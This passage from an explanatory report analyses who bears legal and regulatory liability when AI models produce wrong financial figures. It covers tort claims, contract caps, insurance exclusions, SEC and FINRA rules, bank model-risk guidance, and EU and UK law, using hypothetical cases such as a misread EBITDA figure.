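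A shop owner can defend reliance more easily than a private equity firm can. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, discussing a draft of the taskforce's statement, lists facts that could matter, such as whether the user could tell she was dealing with a chatbot and whether the chatbot was well known to hallucinate. Even when reliance is reasonable enough for the claim to succeed, a court can reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that this is more likely for commercial users. If a court held the buyer 40% responsible for not checking Pell's filing, the buyer's $252 million claim would fall to about $151 million.

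The buyer might also want to sue the company that made the model. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A company that sells a tool for reading filings can foresee that it might misread a table, so this view may protect it less than the maker of a chatbot. But the company could reply that the advisory firm should have checked the figure, and its contract will usually limit what it owes.

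Proving that the error caused the loss should be fairly simple for a single figure, because the buyer would have seen $204 million without the misreading or with a proper check. Proving causation would be harder if several tools had each raised the valuation a little and no single error was decisive. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not then rely on showing that each party materially contributed to the damage, as English courts already allow in some industrial disease cases.

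### How contracts divide the loss

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that a contract will often decide who bears the risk. Two contracts matter in the Pell case, one between the model provider and the advisory firm and one between the firm and its client. Each may contain a disclaimer, which denies responsibility for accuracy, and a cap, which limits how much one side can owe the other. Software companies commonly cap their liability at the fees paid over the past year.

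Suppose the advisory firm pays the provider $300,000 a year, and the provider's liability is capped at the same amount. The firm has capped its own liability to the buyer at $5 million. Its professional indemnity insurance covers claims over negligent work, but the firm pays the first $500,000 of any claim itself. The table covers the case where the provider and the firm are both liable up to their caps.

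| USD millions | Insurer pays | Insurer excludes AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 247.0 | 247.0 |
| Advisory firm | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Insurer | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Model provider | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total loss | 252.0 | 252.0 |

The buyer bears 98% of the loss even though it wins its case. If the provider's disclaimer holds, the insurer or the firm pays the provider's $300,000 instead. The buyer could have negotiated a higher cap, but the firm would probably have charged more for it. Checking the EBITDA figure protects a client with this much at stake better than the right to sue does.

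Disclaimers can also prevent a claim from arising. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a careless reference about the finances of one of the agency's customers. Britain's highest court held that a bank could owe a duty of care for such a statement, but the agency's claim failed because this bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

A small-print warning under a chatbot may not work as well. In the Munich case, Google could not shift the job of checking to its users. Many countries restrict terms that exclude liability to consumers, and courts generally refuse to let a company limit its liability for its own fraud. A bank that advertises its chatbot as a reliable source on the bank's charges would also have trouble arguing that no sensible customer would believe the chatbot.

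Sometimes the law caps a firm's liability. Deloitte's letters to the Australian department include a notice that a scheme approved under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability. The department did not need to test that limit because it wanted only its last payment back. For most clients, a contract term that ties payment to accurate work and requires the firm to disclose its use of AI would be easier to enforce than a claim for damages.

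### Insurance and AI exclusions

Whether insurance covers an AI error can depend on whether a person or the AI system gave it to the customer. Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025) reports that British professional indemnity policies usually cover negligent advice from a business, but typically not misinformation that an AI system gives a customer directly. Lawyers attribute the gap to long-standing standard exclusions. An ordinary policy would therefore probably cover the analyst's report on Pell, because a person reviewed and signed it, but might not cover the bank's chatbot.

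Insurers have also begun to write AI exclusions. In the United States, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that include professional liability. Claims Journal reported in a July 2026 headline that interest in such exclusions was growing, but it is unclear how many professional indemnity policies contain them.

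An exclusion for any claim arising from the use of AI could affect even firms that barely use it. An insurer could refuse to pay a claim over a report in which an analyst used a model to find one number. The firm and the insurer might then argue over whether the $240 million came from the model or from the analyst's typing error, and the firm would need records of its prompts and the model's replies to prove its case.

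Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. According to PYMNTS, the insurance market Lloyd's of London introduced policies in May 2025 through a start-up called Armilla. They cover legal claims against a business whose AI product performs badly and harms a customer or someone else. Such a policy would suit the bank with the chatbot. It would not help a private equity firm whose own analyst misread Pell's EBITDA, because nobody outside the firm would have a claim.

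## What financial regulators require of firms that use these answers

Financial regulation applies to a wrong figure whether a person or a language model produced it. Regulators can punish a firm even if nobody has lost money, whereas a negligence claim requires a loss. The fault regulators must prove depends on who made the statement.

| Who makes the statement | Main US rule | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
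| Listed company, in any public statement | Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness |
| Listed company, in an offering document | Section 11 of the Securities Act | None |
| Chief executive and finance chief, in a 10-K or 10-Q | Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Knowledge, for criminal liability |
| Investment adviser | Section 206 of the Advisers Act | Negligence, for parts of it |
| Broker-dealer | FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | No intent needed; unreasonable supervision is enough |
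| Research analyst | Regulation AC | Certifying a view the analyst does not hold |
| Bank | General duty to operate safely | Unsafe or unsound practice |

### When a listed company's error is material

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also covers omissions that make a statement misleading. Investors who sue under the rule must prove that they relied on the statement and lost money, but the SEC does not have to prove either.

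The Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2011) that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. If Harrow Tools uses a model to draft its earnings release and then publishes it, Harrow, not the model's provider, is the maker of the statement.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. No fixed percentage applies. Suppose Harrow earned $3.60 a share, but the model's draft gives $3.66 and nobody notices. The error is less than 2%, well below the 5% that many accountants use as a rule of thumb. But if analysts had expected $3.65, the error hides the fact that Harrow missed their forecast. The SEC staff's 1999 guidance on materiality lists hiding a missed forecast among the reasons a small misstatement can be material.

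The jump in Lyft's share price is strong evidence that its mistaken margin forecast was material. A slightly wrong growth rate for a minor segment usually would not be material.

### Whether publishing unchecked answers is reckless

Rule 10b-5 also requires scienter, which the Supreme Court has defined as a mental state that includes intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Negligence is not enough. The Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts accept it. Recklessness is commonly defined as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors. The danger must be either known to the speaker or so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

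A company that publishes a model's figures unchecked does not automatically meet this test. Suppose its tool makes errors as often as Claude Code did in the investment memos, about 0.64 contradicted claims per document, and one in ten of those errors is material. At most about 6% of the company's releases would then contain a material error. Ordinary care would still call for a check, because checking takes little effort and a false release can do a lot of damage. But a court could see the failure to check as only ordinary carelessness, especially if someone had glanced at the draft.

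Other facts would make recklessness easier to prove. The company might have tested the tool and seen it fail on similar figures, or removed human review despite staff objections. The figure might also contradict the company's own ledger. Investors often try to show scienter by citing internal records that were available to executives, and a company has much better records of its own revenue than an outside analyst. Executives who learn of the error and leave it uncorrected can no longer claim it was accidental.

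Investors would still have trouble getting such a case past its first stage. Under *Tellabs* (2007), the facts in their complaint must make scienter at least as likely as any innocent explanation. The firm could plausibly, and often truthfully, explain that the software made a mistake and nobody noticed.

Forecasts have extra protection in most private suits, where investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Even a reckless failure to check the model's draft would not be enough. When a company is offering or selling securities, the SEC needs to prove only negligence under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act.

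### Offering documents and certified accounts

Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter. If the registration statement for a share or bond offering contains a material error, the company is liable to people who bought the securities, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Buyers usually do not have to prove that they read the document, though they must show that their securities came from that offering.

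Suppose Harrow sells 10 million new shares at $45, and the registration statement contains a wrong figure from a language model. After Harrow corrects the figure, the buyers sell at $38, losing $7 a share, and sue. If Harrow proves that $3 of the fall came from a general market decline, it owes $4 a share, or $40 million.

Directors, the officers who signed, and the banks that underwrote the offering can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation, but Harrow itself cannot. An underwriter that relied on a model's summary of the accounts without opening them would find it hard to show that its investigation was reasonable.

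An error in an annual report can also fall under Section 11, because established companies often incorporate their 10-Ks and 10-Qs by reference into offering documents. An earnings release usually isn't incorporated unless the company chooses to include it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each 10-K and 10-Q. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the accounts fairly present the company's position, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. An officer who did not know that a model had supplied a wrong number has not committed a crime by signing. The statement about controls is harder to defend if the company had no procedure for checking the model's output. Public companies must also keep accurate books and adequate accounting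 controls, and the SEC can enforce those duties without proving that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

Executives can lose pay over accounting errors that were not their fault. Stock exchange rules that took effect in 2023 require a listed company that restates its accounts to recover incentive pay it would not have awarded under the corrected figures. If Harrow's finance chief received $1 million because earnings reached $3.65 a share, and a restatement lowers them to $3.60, Harrow must recover the money regardless of who or what made the mistake.

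### Investment advisers

The SEC has to prove less against an investment adviser, who is paid to advise clients or manage their money, than against a listed company under Rule 10b-5. Section 206(1) of the Investment Advisers Act requires scienter, but negligence is enough under Section 206(2), which prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on clients, and Section 206(4), which covers the SEC's specific rules on advertising, compliance and private funds.

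Advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the client's best interest. In 2019, the SEC interpreted this duty to include investigating an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who takes a figure from a model without opening the filing would struggle to show that they had investigated enough.

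In the earlier valuation of Harrow, one wrong margin made overpriced shares look cheap. An adviser who relied on it would tell clients to buy instead of sell, so the error is material. The SEC would have to show only that a reasonably careful adviser would have caught the error, not that this adviser knew about it. Clients cannot claim damages under Section 206 and would have to sue under state law or Rule 10b-5.

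Advisers must also have written policies designed to prevent violations, and must review those policies every year. An adviser whose staff use chatbots for research without any policy could breach this rule even if every answer is correct. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the SEC's investment management director told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI.

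### Delphia, Global Predictions and later cases

The SEC's best-known AI cases against advisers concern false claims about using AI. In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions totaling $400,000 (SEC, 2024). Delphia's share was $225,000 and Global Predictions' was $175,000 (WilmerHale, *SEC Brings Two More "AI Washing" Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers*, 2024).

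Toronto-based Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used client data to choose investments. It made the claims in its SEC filings, in a press release and on its website, according to FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions out of $400,000 for "AI washing"*. Both Delphia and Global Predictions promised recommendations based on AI that they had allegedly never developed, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024).

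In 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about how much human help its AI drive-through ordering system needed. It also sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were making.

The SEC brought none of these four cases because a model had misread a filing or invented a figure, so they are a poor guide to how the agency would treat a hallucination. But they do matter to firms that advertise accuracy. The SEC's allegations against Delphia and Global Predictions included violations of its Marketing Rule, as Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement Actions for "AI Washing"* (2024) notes. That rule requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate their factual claims if the SEC asks.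 An adviser that advertised "99% accurate answers" would need better evidence than a vendor's report of a 99% score on FinanceBench.

### Broker-dealers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Its Rule 2210 requires a firm's communications to be fair and balanced and to give a sound basis for evaluating the facts. The rule also prohibits false or misleading claims, and FINRA does not have to prove that the firm meant to mislead.

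FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Regulatory Notice 24-09, 2024) confirms that these standards apply whether a person or a tool generates the communication. If a broker's chatbot gives a customer 40.0% as Harrow's operating margin, the firm has made a false statement, even if it bought the tool from another company. The notice also covers AI features in products a firm already uses.

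Rule 2210 generally requires a supervisor to approve a communication before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. That works for a brochure but is hard to apply to a chatbot's reply, which doesn't exist until a customer asks a question. A firm can limit the chatbot to approved text, which makes it less useful, or rely on testing and later review where the rules allow.

Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for the firm's business. Even a good system misses some errors, so a single wrong answer does not prove a violation. A firm that lets staff send model-written figures to clients without review can violate the rule even if no error is known.

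FINRA has been less definite about how much checking is reasonable. The 2024 notice says that if firms use AI in their supervisory systems, for example to review emails, their policies "should address" the model's reliability and accuracy. The corresponding sentence in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says "may consider" instead. The notice created no new requirements, so the change probably makes little legal difference, but it gives firms more discretion.

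The 2025 report is more practical. It says member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them, so the errors that FinanceBench measures are directly relevant to brokers. It suggests testing models for accuracy, having people review outputs, storing prompts and outputs, and recording which model version a firm used and when. These records would help a firm trace how a wrong figure reached a client.

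FINRA defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. The claim that Harrow's margin rose because steel became cheaper might fall outside this definition if it happened to be true. Under Rule 2210, a firm would still struggle to show that it had a sound basis for the claim.

FINRA's next report came out on December 7, 2026. A quarter of member firms told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors, as the agent that valued Harrow did. It suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. Without that access, an agent could not trade on a wrong valuation, but a person who believed the valuation could still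 place the order.

### Research analysts

Under the SEC's Regulation AC, a research report must include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects their personal views about the securities. The analyst must also disclose whether any of their pay depends on those views.

The certification covers whether the analyst's stated views are sincere, so it does little to prevent factual errors. An analyst who relies on the wrong EBITDA for Pell Foods and sincerely recommends the shares has still certified truthfully. If a model writes the recommendation and the analyst signs it without forming an opinion, the certification may be false even when every figure is right.

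FINRA's Rule 2241 requires firms that publish research on shares to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the purported facts in their reports come from reliable information, and that any recommendation or price target has a reasonable basis. A company's 10-K clearly counts as reliable information, but a model's answer about it is harder to defend, particularly if the firm has never measured how often such answers are wrong. A link to the right page and table cell would help the firm show that a figure came from the filing.

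### Banks and the 2026 guidance on models

For 15 years, US banks managed the risk of faulty models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Many articles on AI in banking still cite SR 11-7.

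A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether Pell will repay its loan, but not a language model that reads Pell's EBITDA from a filing. However, the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk, so a bank that feeds the language model's figure into its credit model still has a reason to check that figure.

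Even for covered models, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations on risk management and governance. A bank that made large loans based on unchecked figures could therefore face action despite the footnote.

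Examiners are still paying attention to the excluded tools. By June 2026, they had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

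On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that mainly covers generative AI and agents. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", the term the US government adopted for AI in a 2026 executive order. The framework has 16 components, including testing, human oversight and vendor risk. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

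The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, it suggests that a simple program authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

A bank should be careful in applying that example to credit memos. A model that drafts a memo on Pell doesn't start any transactions, but if the loan officer doesn't check the memo's EBITDA figure, that figure effectively sets the size of the loan, and an error can make the loan too large. This use therefore needs strong controls even though a person signs the memo.

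### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European regulators also apply existing duties to AI. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued a statement on AI in investment services for retail clients. Firms must still act in their clients' best interests, and their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use tools like ChatGPT without senior management's approval. EU law separately requires the information firms give clients to be fair, clear and not misleading.

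The EU's AI Act adds strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. In finance, the high-risk uses are:

- assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance

A tool that answers questions about company filings is on neither list. The strict requirements also don't apply to a bank that uses one to decide on a loan to Pell, because Pell is a company. They do apply if the bank uses AI to assess the shop owner's personal creditworthiness.

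The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should confirm which date applies to its system.

For published statements, EU market abuse law can be tougher than Rule 10b-5. It prohibits spreading information that could mislead the market and that the person knew, or ought to have known, was false. This standard is much closer to negligence than to recklessness, so a company or analyst that skipped an easy check would face more legal risk in Europe. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. However, British investors who sue a listed company over its published reports generally have to show that a senior manager knew of the error or was reckless, much as American investors do.

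The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. The FCA relies on duties such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It can also hold a senior manager personally responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The Bank of England's model risk principles for large banks discuss AI and have no exclusion like the one in the American footnote.

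### Whether existing duties are enough

The case for relying on existing duties is that most already apply to the statement, whatever tool produced it. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). A detailed rule could also become outdated quickly. One written around FinanceBench's 2023 results would have been designed for much weaker systems than those of 2026.

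Debevoise's *FINRA Issues Brief Reminder on Managing Generative AI Risk in Supervisory Tools* (2024) contrasts FINRA's reliance on existing rules with the SEC's early proposal for new ones. The SEC's 2023 proposal covered conflicts of interest in predictive technology and would have done little about wrong figures. The agency withdrew it in 2025.

Supporters of new rules can point to how little the current guidance requires. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, rightly argues that banks must face AI's risks even without definitive guidance, but a bank that wants to comply still has to guess how much testing an examiner will consider enough. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to take the opposite approach from the federal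 banking agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized regulators' wait-and-see approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

The existing duties seem adequate for a single wrong figure. An adviser can be liable for negligence, a company selling securities can be liable without fault, and a broker is responsible for its chatbot's answers. The main gap is that investors usually cannot recover under Rule 10b-5 for a careless error in a listed company's ordinary announcements. The gap also exists when an accountant makes the mistake, so the use of AI alone is a weak reason to close it.

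The argument for new rules is stronger when many firms use the same few models. If a model misreads a common type of table, dozens of analysts could make the same mistake on the same day, even though each firm might have taken reasonable care. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers a similar risk within a single bank, where several models can fail together because they share data or assumptions. But a firm can meet its duty to supervise its own staff without learning that its competitors have the same problem.

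Regulators could detect such shared errors if firms reported serious errors, including those caught before anyone relied on them. The logs FINRA suggests would contain much of the necessary information, but neither its guidance nor the OCC's framework requires firms to report it.
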